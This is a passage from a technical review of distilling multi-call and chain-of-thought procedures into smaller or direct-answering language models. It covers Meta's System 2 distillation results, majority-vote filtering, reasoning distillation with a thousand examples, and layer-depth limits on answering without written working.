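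Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets most of its abilities from pre-training, its original training on a vast body of text, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use them. This suggests the hypothesis that a small set of recorded answers can select a behaviour the student can already produce, such as a format, a density or a tone, but cannot add missing knowledge or skill. The researchers also warn that training on answers beyond the student's knowledge may teach it to guess.

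*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes a similar idea measurable. It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, and examines how much shorter that program becomes when it can use a pre-trained model. For mathematics, translation and instruction-following, programs of a few kilobytes that used such a model were enough for strong performance. This supports the claim that the model already contains most of what these tasks require, though a few kilobytes can still hold some new information.

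Several results would count against the selection hypothesis. After training on a few hundred examples, a student might solve problems it could never solve before, under any prompt and in any number of attempts. The same examples might work just as well on a student whose pre-training covered far less of the subject. Accuracy might also rise steadily with the number of examples, instead of jumping early and then levelling off as the hypothesis predicts.

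The first of these is hard to establish, because an ability that a model has but does not show looks the same as one it lacks. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring what the student absorbs during training instead. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on example *i* just before the student trains on it, and *L* the average loss on new examples after training. The excess description length is then

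EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − *L*).

Suppose two students start with a loss of 5 bits per answer and end with 2. The first stays at 5 for ten examples and then drops to 2, so its EDL is 10 × 3 = 30 bits. The second improves steadily over 10,000 examples, so its excess loss averages 1.5 bits and its EDL is 15,000 bits. The first student probably had the ability already, while the second probably had to learn it. *Bits That Count* applies this measure to language models and reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits from a single example can often produce much of its best performance.

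Donoway and colleagues show with toy models that learning the answer format also produces an early drop in loss, so the drop does not prove selection. They also show that one example can sometimes determine which of several rules applies, so a student could take in very little information and still end up with a rule it had not used before.

The hypothesis fits the evidence on isolated facts well. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes fine-tuning models to match terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do, with their identifiers. The identifiers are essentially arbitrary numbers, so knowing some helps little with the rest. Training carried over to only 5.8% of 379 terms that were not in the training set. Most of that success came from about 40 terms for which the model had occasionally produced the right identifier before fine-tuning, when sampled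 at random. Success on the other 338 was negligible.

### A thousand worked solutions

Mathematical reasoning is a harder test for the hypothesis, because a few hundred examples can produce very large gains. In three experiments, researchers trained 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on solutions that showed all the reasoning before the answer. The student models therefore learned to write intermediate steps, unlike the summarisers, which learned to skip them.

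In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions with solutions by a Gemini reasoning model. They removed questions that either of two Qwen models could answer without further training, and chose 1,000 of the rest for difficulty and variety. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) selected 817 problems from tens of millions and used solutions written by people and several models.

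In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) took the problems set between 1983 and 2023 in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, and recorded one solution to each by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They did not select among the examples. The number of examples, 920, and the scores come from an earlier account of the work, *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025). The table shows accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

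| Experiment | Student | Examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B base | 920 | 16.8% | 61.2% |

The first two students are the same model, so the ten-point difference in their starting scores comes from the testing method. That difference is too small to explain the gains. Hu and colleagues also tested their student on AIME 2025, which took place after Qwen2.5 came out, and its accuracy rose from 8.3% to about 50%. The student also beat three versions of the base model that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct attempts. Those versions had trained on 8,000 to 57,000 problems, and the best reached 50.6% on AIME 2024.

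Muennighoff and colleagues believe that the ability to reason was already in the model and that training "just activates it". One reason to agree is that the student improved a great deal even though an automatic grader marked only 53.6% of their recorded solutions correct. It was presumably learning how to approach a problem more than the mathematics in each solution. Training on all 59,000 questions raised the AIME score only from 50.0% to 53.3%, a difference of one problem.

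*LIMO* provides the most direct test of what the student needs to know beforehand. Ye and colleagues trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 solutions. It matches their main student in size and architecture, but its pre-training data were poorer, especially in mathematics and code. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, against 57.1% for the main student, and 60.4% against 94.8% on MATH500, a set of easier competition problems. Because these are final scores, some of the difference probably existed before training. Still, the 817 solutions were not enough to make up for weaker pre-training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples, but such a figure means little unless we know which model was trained.

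### Had the student been able to solve these problems already?

Some results are harder to explain by selection alone. On problems from the February 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, the base model that Hu and colleagues used had a 10.0% chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts. After training, it solved 34.6% in a single attempt. Training evidently enabled the model to solve problems that it could rarely solve before.

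The comparison is unequal, though, because the student wrote much more. It averaged about 16,600 tokens per attempt, while eight attempts by the base model totaled about 7,800. The base model may have been capable of each step but stopped long before combining enough of them. Muennighoff and colleagues took the most common answer from up to 64 attempts by their untrained model, and it still did worse than the student. But a vote cannot select a correct answer that appears only once or twice, so this does not settle the question either.

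The students picked up their teacher's phrasing. Hu and colleagues' student used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" about as often as DeepSeek-R1, while the base model rarely did. When the researchers blocked these words, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, still three times the base model's. The student sometimes wrote equivalent phrases in Chinese instead. It seems to have learned to check its work and try another approach, as well as the words that usually go with doing so.

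A broader hypothesis is that a small set of examples can teach a way of working, which can greatly raise accuracy if the student model can already do most of the individual steps. Whether the result counts as a new skill is partly a matter of definition, and it matters less to someone copying a procedure than whether the student can do the steps.

Snell, who also worked on the ChatGPT study, reports stronger evidence that fine-tuning can add abilities. He fine-tuned partly pre-trained versions of OpenLLaMA on exam questions and school mathematics. Such models usually score near chance until some point in pre-training, then start to improve. Fine-tuning moved that point earlier, and more fine-tuning data moved it earlier still. Some models that had seemed incapable of a task when given examples in the prompt could therefore do it after fine-tuning.

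Snell concludes that training on a specific task can introduce new abilities efficiently. But on the exam questions, fine-tuning that changed each weight matrix along only one direction worked about as well as changing all the weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* similarly reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half the gain from fine-tuning. If such small changes are enough, the model probably already had much of the ability. The effect of more data fits better with training teaching the model something new, so the evidence is mixed. It shows that a model may still be able to learn a task from a modest amount of data when prompting fails.

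### When more examples help

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on between 50 and 20,000 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions and sorted the AIME 2024 problems by difficulty. On medium problems, the model averaged about 10% before this training. Reaching about 90% took at least 500 solutions, whichever branch of mathematics they came from. On hard problems, models trained on about 1,000 solutions averaged roughly 25%. Accuracy then rose with the logarithm of the number of solutions and levelled off at around 65%, even for models that other groups had trained on far larger sets. Nearly every model failed on the very hardest problems.

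The jump on medium problems comes partly from how difficulty was defined. The researchers graded difficulty by how well various models did, including the students from *s1* and *LIMO*, so problems those students had learned to solve tended to count as medium. The slower progress on hard problems is more informative.

Sun and colleagues attribute it to errors that build up over many steps. They split one geometry problem into four parts and gave each part separately to a later version of the *s1* student. The student got the first two right every time, the third 87.5% of the time and the last 37.5%. Multiplying the four rates gives about 33%, close to its 37.5% on the whole problem. By the same reasoning, a ten-step solution succeeds about 60% of the time if each step is 95% reliable, and about 90% of the time if each is 99% reliable. A student may learn the approach from a few hundred examples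 but need many thousands to carry it out reliably.

Results differ on whether careful selection can replace quantity. In *s1*, a model trained on 1,000 randomly chosen solutions scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, against 50.0% for one trained on the selected solutions. That difference is four problems out of thirty, so chance could account for part of it. Sun and colleagues found a difference of only about one percentage point between selected and random sets. The kind of solution seems to matter more. Sun and colleagues got worse results from the shortest solutions and from Gemini's than from DeepSeek-R1's longer ones. When Ye and colleagues trained their student on 100,000 step-by-step solutions from a public collection, its score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%.

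### What to expect when copying a procedure

Most of these experiments recorded the answers of a single model, so applying their results to multi-call procedures is an inference. From a few dozen examples, a student is most likely to learn properties it can already produce on request, such as length, layout, density and tone. The evidence for such small numbers comes from the summarisation experiments, which are an easy case because the input contains the facts. The ChatGPT study found strong imitation of style, but it reports style measurements only at 20 million tokens or more. *Position* (2026) recommends training on answers without reasoning for tasks that depend mainly on recognising patterns, and predicts that this will work poorly for algorithmic tasks and unfamiliar kinds of input.

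If the procedure does better because it checks its work and tries other approaches, 500 to 1,000 examples may be enough to teach a strong student to do the same in writing. That may reduce the number of calls, but not necessarily the cost. On AIME 2024, Hu and colleagues' student wrote twelve times as many tokens per answer as the base model. Their results also don't show that a student could learn to answer directly.

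Thousands of examples are probably necessary when the right output depends on details that vary from one input to the next. A critic call, for instance, may correct a different mistake in every draft. Twenty corrected drafts can show the student what a good final version looks like, but they cover few of the mistakes it will have to avoid. The 6,000 factual questions and the slow progress on hard mathematics problems both suggest that such cases need more examples, though neither experiment involved a critic.

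More examples will not help much if the procedure relies on knowledge that the student lacks and cannot find in the input, such as facts that a larger model recalls or that one call retrieves from the web. The student would have to learn each fact separately. A better choice is a stronger student, or one that keeps the search step, as *Position* suggests. Small students may also struggle with long reasoning. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes small models that copied the form of a larger model's reasoning without its logic.

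Putting a few recorded pairs in the untrained student's prompt and sampling it several dozen times on new inputs is a quick way to check whether a small training set is likely to help. If good outputs turn up occasionally, a small training set will probably make them more common. If none do, Snell's results suggest that it is still worth training on a few hundred pairs before choosing a larger model. Training on 10, 100 and then 1,000 pairs would show whether the student is still improving. Evaluations should check the content of answers separately from their style, because the crowd workers who compared students with ChatGPT often missed factual errors in fluent answers.

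## One model as teacher and student: Meta's prompting experiments

Yu and colleagues at Meta used Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from 2023, as both teacher and student. Any improvement must therefore come from the procedure, the selection of recorded pairs, or practice on the task.

*Distilling System 2 into System 1* takes the two terms in its title from psychology, where System 1 is fast, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow, effortful thinking. A driver plans a new route to work carefully at first, but after enough trips drives it without thinking. Yu and colleagues use System 2 for any method in which the model writes intermediate steps and System 1 for direct answers. They got good results with three multi-call procedures but not with chain-of-thought prompting on school mathematics.

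### The three procedures

Questions that are clear to people can be ambiguous to a model. *Rephrase and Respond* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking GPT-4 whether Mother Teresa was born in an even month, where the model could take "even month" to mean a month with an even number of days. The paper's method has the model restate the question before answering it. The version that Yu and colleagues distilled does this in two calls.

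The Meta researchers tested the procedure on two puzzles. In the first, the model must join the last letters of two words, so that "Edgar Bob" gives "rb". In the second, a coin starts heads up, several people either flip it or leave it alone, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. For the letter puzzle, the first prompt also tells the model to separate the two words and leave them unchanged. Some of the procedure's benefit may therefore come from a person's knowledge of where the model tends to go wrong.

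System 2 Attention removes misleading material from the prompt. In an example from Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, a user asks which American actor performs with the band Dogstar and suggests Johnny Depp. Llama-2-70B-chat agreed and made up details about Depp's role in the band. With System 2 Attention, the first call copies out the question without the user's opinion, and the second call answers that version. The model then correctly named Keanu Reeves. On 200 trivia questions that included a user's opinion, the procedure raised accuracy from 62.8% to 80.3%, compared with 82.0% when the prompts contained no opinions.

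Branch-Solve-Merge makes more calls. In *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation*, Saha, Levy and colleagues (2023) used it to have a model judge which of two chatbot answers is better. In the first call, the model reads the user's question and lists criteria, such as relevance and clarity. It then scores both answers from 1 to 5 on each criterion, using a separate call for each, and a last step combines the scores into a verdict for one answer or a tie. This takes seven calls with five criteria, the maximum in Yu and colleagues' prompt.

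In one of Yu and colleagues' training examples, a user complains of watery coffee. Assistant A blames the amount of coffee, too fine a grind and the water, while assistant B only asks how the user makes it. The procedure scored assistant A 4 out of 5 on all five criteria and assistant B 1 or 2, so it chose A. The student in the main experiment learned to give that verdict directly from the question and the two answers.

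### Results

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the first three tasks and the percentage of verdicts that agree with human experts for the judging tasks. OASST2 is a public collection of conversations with AI assistants, and MT-bench is a separate test for which the student had no training examples.

| Task | Training inputs | Direct answer | Procedure | Student | Tokens written, procedure | Tokens written, student |
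|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | 200 | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 42 | 26 |
| Coin flips | 20,000 | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112 | 50 |
| Trivia with a user's opinion | 6,668 | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147 | 56 |
| Judging, OASST2 | 19,672 | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 2,118 | 4 |
| Judging, MT-bench | none | 28.1% | 64.5% | 72.4% | 2,063 | 4 |

On coin flips, the student kept 93% of the procedure's gain over direct answers. On every other task, it gained more than the procedure did. The largest difference was on the last-letters task, where the procedure gained 14.5 points and the student gained 68.

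The student probably did not memorise the letters. Yu and colleagues made 600 questions from 1,200 different words and split the questions equally between training, validation and testing. With two words per question, each word was probably used only once, so the test words would not have appeared in training. Training also took only three updates to the model's weights, which seems too few to teach a model to spell. Presumably Llama-2 could already find last letters and learned to do so reliably when asked.

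Token savings were modest on the puzzles and very large in judging, where the procedure wrote 529 tokens for every one the student wrote. That ratio overstates the difference in cost, because a judge also has to read the question and both answers. Yu and colleagues estimate that the procedure costs five to six times as much as ordinary judging.

Recording the training data was expensive because every input went through the procedure more than once. For each trivia question, Yu and colleagues generated 20 answers, at two calls each, and made one more call to combine them. That came to 41 calls per question and about 273,000 for the whole training set. The student saves one call per question, so if all calls cost the same, it would have to answer about 273,000 questions to break even. The judge breaks even after roughly 46,000 verdicts because it replaces up to seven calls with one. Instructor's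 summariser needed 28 summaries to break even.

### Filtering by agreement

Yu and colleagues did not use any correct answers in training, so they relied on agreement between runs to decide which outputs to record. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) describes an earlier use of this idea, in which a model writes its own practice questions and keeps only those it answers very consistently.

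For the two puzzles, Yu and colleagues sampled eight answers per question, recorded the majority answer and discarded questions without a majority. Trivia answers are whole sentences that rarely match exactly, so the researchers showed the model its 20 answers and asked it to write one consistent with most of them.

For judging, Meta's researchers ran the procedure on each pair of chatbot answers in both orders and kept the pair only if the same answer won both times. Model judges often have a position bias, meaning their verdict depends on which answer comes first. In the OASST2 test, the procedure's verdict changed with the order in 30.4% of cases. If the training set was similar, about 13,700 of the 19,672 pairs passed the filter.

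Without the filter, the student's accuracy on last letters was 87.5% instead of 98.0%, a difference of 21 questions out of 200. On trivia, it was 78.6% instead of 81.3%. There is no such comparison for the judging filter.

To see why voting helps, consider a yes/no question that a model answers correctly in 60% of runs. The chance that at least five of nine independent runs are right is

Σₖ C(9, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.73, for *k* = 5 to 9,

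where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of nine. If the model is right in only 40% of runs, the majority is right just 27% of the time, so voting makes things worse. In a set with equal numbers of both kinds of question, the model is right half the time on average, and voting leaves that average unchanged.

A stricter filter has a stronger effect in both directions. Requiring at least seven of the nine runs to agree removes about three-quarters of the questions. Of the remaining answers, 90% are right on the 60% questions and 90% are wrong on the 40% questions.

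Running the same model more times does not solve this problem, because its chance of answering a given question correctly stays the same. Separately trained models may differ in that chance. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes small models trained on the same multiplication problems with different random seeds. Their accuracy on slightly harder problems varied widely, and a vote across several of them gave more reliable training answers.

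Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, because wrong answers tend to differ from run to run. Suppose the rephrasing procedure has a 44.5% chance of getting any last-letter question right and its wrong answers rarely match. At least five of eight runs would then be right on about a quarter of the questions, so a filter that required five matching answers would keep about 50 of the 200 pairs, nearly all of them correct. Real questions vary in difficulty, however, and Yu and colleagues do not report how many pairs they kept.

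Swapping the order catches verdicts that depend on position, but it misses other biases. A judge that prefers longer answers will prefer them in either order, and Saha and colleagues list this preference as another common fault of model judges. In the coffee example, the longer answer won and got 4 out of 5 for accuracy, although coffee is more often watery because the grind is too coarse than because it is too fine. The student may learn such errors from the recorded verdicts, and a student built on the same base model as its teacher can also pick up traits that are not visible in the teacher's outputs.

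### How a student can beat its teacher

The comparison on last letters is somewhat unfair to the teacher. The teacher's 44.5% is apparently the accuracy of a single run, while the student's training answers came from a vote over eight runs. A fairer comparison would also use a vote over eight runs for the teacher's answer to each test question, but Yu and colleagues do not report that figure.

Voting cannot be the whole explanation, because the student scored 87.5% even without the filter. If its training answers were about as accurate as the procedure was in the test, more than half of them were wrong. A student can still learn the right rule if the errors are scattered, because all the correct pairs fit the rule of taking the last letters and no simple rule fits mistakes that differ from one question to the next.

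The same point follows from the training loss, which pushes the student towards the procedure's probabilities. Suppose that for "Edgar Bob" the procedure writes the correct answer, "rb", in 45% of runs and divides the rest among "ob", "eb" and several other pairs. A student that matched these probabilities exactly and always wrote its most likely answer would get this name right every time.

The student also avoids one source of error, because it skips the rewriting step and reads the original question. In the full procedure, the second call sees only the rewritten question, so if the rewriting changes a word, the answer will usually be wrong. The prompt's instruction to leave the words unchanged suggests that this was a problem.

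The student has less room to improve on the teacher with coin flips, because each question has only one possible wrong answer. If the procedure usually gets a certain kind of story wrong, a vote will usually select the wrong answer and the student will learn it. This may be why the coin-flip student did slightly worse than the procedure, though Yu and colleagues did not test this.

The design of the trivia test may have helped the student. Weston and Sukhbaatar describe three kinds of comment in these questions: the user suggests the right answer, suggests a wrong one or doubts the right one. The correct answer therefore always follows the words "I don't think the answer is". A student could learn this pattern from thousands of examples and give the answer that the user rejects. The procedure cannot use this clue, because its first call removes the comment.

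The student also scored highest on the 50 test questions without a comment, with 78.6% against 73.8% for direct answers and 69.3% for the procedure. The pattern in the comments cannot explain that result, but the lead over direct answers is only two or three questions. A test with differently worded comments, including some expressing doubt about a wrong answer, would show how much the student relied on the pattern.

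### How much of the gain was practice?

A model may improve just from training on the task, even if the procedure adds nothing. To check this, Yu and colleagues also trained Llama-2 on its own direct answers to the last-letter questions, with the same voting filter. Its score rose from 30.0% to 69.5%, so more than half of the student's 68-point gain was possible without rephrasing.

Rephrasing still made a large difference. The student trained on filtered answers from the procedure scored 28.5 points higher than this control, and the student trained on unfiltered answers scored 18 points higher. The comparison lacks a model trained on unfiltered direct answers, which would show how much of the control's improvement came from voting.

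On coin flips, a model trained on its own direct answers scored 54.5%, slightly worse than before training. Changing the wording of the question had a larger effect. When Yu and colleagues added "Flip means reverse", the untrained model's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 66.8%, but it fell to 52.9% when they also told the model to answer yes or no. The student scored between 74.5% and 78.9% on all three versions. It outscored the untrained model by about 20 points with the plain question and 12 points when each model had its best wording.

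The evidence about practice from newer models is conflicting. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained each model on its own solutions without checking them or using a multi-call procedure. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score on a set of recent programming problems rose from 42.4% to 55.3%.

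The training solutions differed from the models' usual output because Zhang and colleagues adjusted the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, and excluded the least likely tokens. They argue that training on these samples makes the model less likely to pick a wrong token at points in a program where only one is correct, while preserving its options where several are reasonable. Adjusting the untrained model's temperature raised its accuracy to at most 43.5%, so the improvement depended on training.

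The method helped much less when Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) tested it for comparison in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on its own majority-vote-filtered solutions to 83 competition mathematics problems, and its accuracy on the same problems rose only from 66.0% to 66.5%. The same model had improved from 34.0% to 41.5% on programming in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so the difference is not due to the model alone. The experiments differed in subject, number of training problems and sampling method. Because the effect of training a model on its own direct answers is hard to predict, it is worth running as a control for each new task.

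### Judging on a different test

The judging student had trained only on OASST2, so MT-bench tests whether what it learned carries over to other questions. These cover eight areas, including writing, mathematics and coding. The student agreed with human experts in 72.4% of cases, compared with 64.5% for Branch-Solve-Merge. The order of the answers changed the student's verdict in 9.1% of cases, compared with 21.1% for Branch-Solve-Merge. Both tests compare chatbot answers, so the change of task is fairly small, but the results rule out the possibility that the student had merely learned the peculiarities of OASST2.

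On MT-bench, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 68.1% of the time when it answered directly and 73.8% when it wrote out its reasoning first. The student's agreement rate fell between the two, although it had beaten GPT-4 under both conditions on OASST2. The student did particularly badly on questions about extracting information from a text, with 61.7% agreement against GPT-4's 76.3%. Its teacher, Branch-Solve-Merge, was also weak on those questions, with only 57.0% agreement.

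Yu and colleagues trained a second student to write the procedure's closing explanation before giving the verdict. Averaged over the eight areas, it agreed with experts 69% of the time, compared with 72% for the student that gave only a verdict. Writing the explanation did not improve the verdicts, perhaps because much of it repeated scores from earlier calls.

A control trained on the model's own direct verdicts averaged about 61%. It is unclear which version of the untrained model the control started from. If it was the one that answers directly, which scored 28.1%, practice and filtering account for about three-quarters of the gain. But the same set of results gives the untrained model an average of about 58%, which is close to its score when it reasons in writing. Either way, Branch-Solve-Merge seems to have added about 11 points.

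### Learning more from a vote

Yu and colleagues train the student only on the answer that wins the vote. Gkountouras and colleagues developed CANON, which uses all the sampled solutions, including those that reach other answers.

1. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer wins.
2. Among the solutions with that answer, CANON picks the one to which the model gave the highest average token probability.
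3. A frozen copy of the model reads this solution as a reference. It then goes through all 32 solutions and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position.
4. The student learns to match those probabilities without seeing the reference.

The frozen copy can act as a teacher only because it has seen the reference solution. Its probabilities show the student where a failed solution starts to go wrong, which a recorded answer cannot show. They also restore the kind of information that Hinton and colleagues' student models got from a classifier's full list of scores.

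On the 83 mathematics problems, CANON raised the accuracy of a single attempt from 66.0% to 76.5%. A version that used a verified correct solution as the reference reached 76.9%, so the vote was nearly as useful as the right answers. The model had trained on the test problems, though without their answers. Its accuracy also rose on other tests, for example from 43.9% to 48.9% on difficult science questions. It solved some problems that it had failed in all 32 attempts before training. The student still writes out its reasoning, so the saving comes from replacing many attempts with one.

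The results also fit how majority voting works. CANON helped most on problems where a narrow majority of solutions was right. It did almost nothing where nearly all the solutions agreed, and it made the model worse where most of them agreed on a wrong answer.

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) describes the same danger in a model that reads charts. The researchers had the model answer 250 questions about bar, line and scatter charts eight times each, then trained it on its majority answers. On pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes, which were not in the training set, its answers became more consistent but less accurate. Its wrong answers also became more entrenched on chart types where the majority had been wrong from the start, notably scatter charts, though the size of this effect varied with the set-up.

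The risk is greater if the model keeps producing new training answers as it learns. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that training on majority votes can improve a model at first and then ruin it, as the model learns to give consistent answers whether or not they are correct. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), researchers avoided this collapse by recording all the majority answers from a fixed earlier version of the model, with about the same final performance. Yu and colleagues also recorded their answers before training began, which protected their students from this feedback but not from errors in the original votes.

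### Filtering by running the code

Running a program is a more direct check than agreement. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) examines how much the accuracy of this check matters when a model trains on its own programs. Improvement on new tasks rose roughly linearly as the share of good programs among those that passed the check increased from a quarter to all of them. A check that lets through fewer mistakes should therefore produce a better student, even with the same number of examples.

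In *Boost, Disentangle, and Customize*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) build a code-generation pipeline around this kind of check and present it as a way to turn System 2 into System 1. Several language models search for a plan to solve a programming problem, adding one idea at a time. To score a partial plan, each model writes a program based on it, and the pipeline runs the programs on tests. If a new idea lowers the share of programs that pass, the pipeline removes it, and a different model explains what went wrong and helps write a replacement.

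The pipeline then groups results from similar problems and trains a small add-on to the student's weights for each group. Another small network determines how to combine the add-ons for each new problem. Du and colleagues argue that programs built on branching, for example, differ too much from those built on recursion for one set of weights to handle both well. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate student for each task.

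Du and colleagues' pipeline only partly teaches direct answers, because its training data include plans as well as programs, so the student learns to write an intermediate step. The search also uses GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a student built on a weaker model may improve because it learns from stronger ones. To measure what the search itself adds, Du and colleagues would need a control student trained on programs that the same models wrote in one call and that passed the same tests.

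## Arithmetic problems, where answers without working are not enough

Distillation failed when Yu and colleagues tried it on school mathematics. They had Llama-2-70B-chat solve each training question in GSM8K ten times with its reasoning written out, then recorded the most common answer without the working, which gave them 7,461 question-answer pairs. The teacher got 52.8% of the test problems right in a single attempt at each, while the student, answering directly, got 7.1%. The untrained model had scored 7.6% on direct answers with eight example questions and answers in its prompt.

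The test has about 1,300 problems, so the scores of the student and the untrained model differed by only about six problems. Sampling the student ten times and taking its most common answer raised its score only to 7.4%. The student had apparently learned little except to keep its answers short. It wrote 18 tokens per problem, compared with 57 for the untrained model and 270 for the teacher.

### Were the recorded answers to blame?

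Only 56.8% of the recorded answers were correct, and the vote removed almost none of the wrong ones. Yu and colleagues kept nearly all of GSM8K's training questions, presumably including many on which the ten runs disagreed widely. The full training set has about 7,470 questions, since Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, set aside a tenth and had 6,725 left. A stricter filter would have left fewer but more accurate pairs.

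But wrong answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the last-letters student did well even without the filter, when more than half of its training answers were probably wrong. More data doesn't close the gap either. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained Mistral 7B on an enlarged version of GSM8K with 378,000 problems, about fifty times as many as the Meta student had. The model scored 38% when trained on answers alone and 68% when trained to write out the working first. More and better pairs would probably have lifted the Meta student well above 7%, but much of the teacher's advantage seems to depend on the written steps.

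### One word problem, with and without working

Magister and colleagues reprint a standard example of an arithmetic problem. Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, so he has 11. Suppose he then sells them all for 2 dollars each. Finding how much money he gets takes three calculations: 2 × 3 = 6, 5 + 6 = 11 and 11 × 2 = 22.

A model that writes out its working can do these one at a time. To write "6", it only has to find the right two numbers and multiply them. The 6 is then part of the text and available from the first layer when the model produces the next number, so each new number needs only one more calculation.

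A model that answers directly has to finish all three calculations before it writes anything. It processes text in a series of layers, and each layer can use only the results of lower layers. If the 6 is ready by layer 20, for example, later layers can add the 5 and then multiply by 2, but if it is ready only in the second-last layer, too few layers remain for both steps. The model can start early, because the vectors at the words "3 balls each" may already hold the 6 before it has read the rest of the question. But it cannot send a result from a high layer back to a low one without writing a token.

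The recorded pair also contains less information than the worked solution. It links the question to 22 but leaves out the 6 and the 11, so the student has to find a calculation that fits. Many wrong calculations also give 22, and the right one for this question may not work for the next. A student may fail because its layers cannot perform the calculation or because the training data never led it to one. The Meta result alone does not show which explanation is correct.

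### How written steps lengthen a computation

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the argument about layers. It compares transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, with Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest chain in which each gate takes the previous gate's output as input. Gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so depth counts the steps that must happen in sequence.

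Their results concern transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. If such a transformer answers directly, it can solve only problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. Writing tokens first does not help if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length. But for any circuit with *T* gates, some transformer can reproduce its output by writing about *T* steps. In the proof, each written token is the output of one gate. The transformer looks up the gate's two inputs in the text so far, computes the result and writes it down, where the next step can read it from the bottom layer. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly concludes that a logarithmic number of steps adds little, while a number proportional to the input length adds real power on sequential problems.

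Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on problems of this kind. In one, the model had to work out the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of five items, like following cups in a shell game. Shallow models solved it when they wrote out the steps, but without them mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing among five options. In another version, the models had to predict the intermediate results during training but could not read them back, which gave them the same information about the method without the longer computation. On the sequential problems, these models always did worse than those that wrote the steps down, so the benefit of written steps goes beyond the extra instruction they provide.

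These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't prove that Llama-2 could not have learned GSM8K, whose problems have only a handful of steps. Li and colleagues point out, for example, that constant-depth circuits cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. The coin-flip puzzle is the same problem, because the coin ends up tails if the number of flips is odd. Yet *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (Ho, Schmid and Yun, 2022) reports that a 60-million-parameter model got every coin-flip question right after training on answers alone. The model also scored 94.2% on a puzzle about people who swap objects, a short version of the rearrangement problem, but only 4.0% on GSM8K. Variety may matter as much as the number of steps, because the puzzles repeat one calculation in a fixed format while each GSM8K problem needs its own.

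The theorems also concern what some setting of the weights could compute, and training may not find that setting. For the rearrangement problem, the claim that direct answers must fail also depends on an unproved assumption about circuits that most specialists believe.

Researchers have begun to measure the limit for real models. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, that a model can perform between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the paper calculates an upper bound of 4,490 operations for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. These figures do not translate into steps of a word problem, because adding up a thousand products inside one layer uses about eleven operations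 in sequence and may accomplish very little of the task.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines a related measure that depends on a model's design and how it runs, so prompting and distillation do not affect it. Across open models, the measure mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Fine-tuning may thus teach a student to use its layers better, but it cannot add layers.

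### Keeping the working in the training targets

One remedy is to train the student to write the steps too. Magister and colleagues had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, write worked solutions to the GSM8K training questions. Showing PaLM the correct answer first raised the share of solutions that ended correctly from 60.0% to 79.4%. In the differences they examined, most of the improvement came from PaLM correcting a wrong or missing step rather than copying the answer onto the same faulty reasoning. They discarded the solutions that still ended wrongly and fine-tuned T5 XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, on the remaining 5,337.

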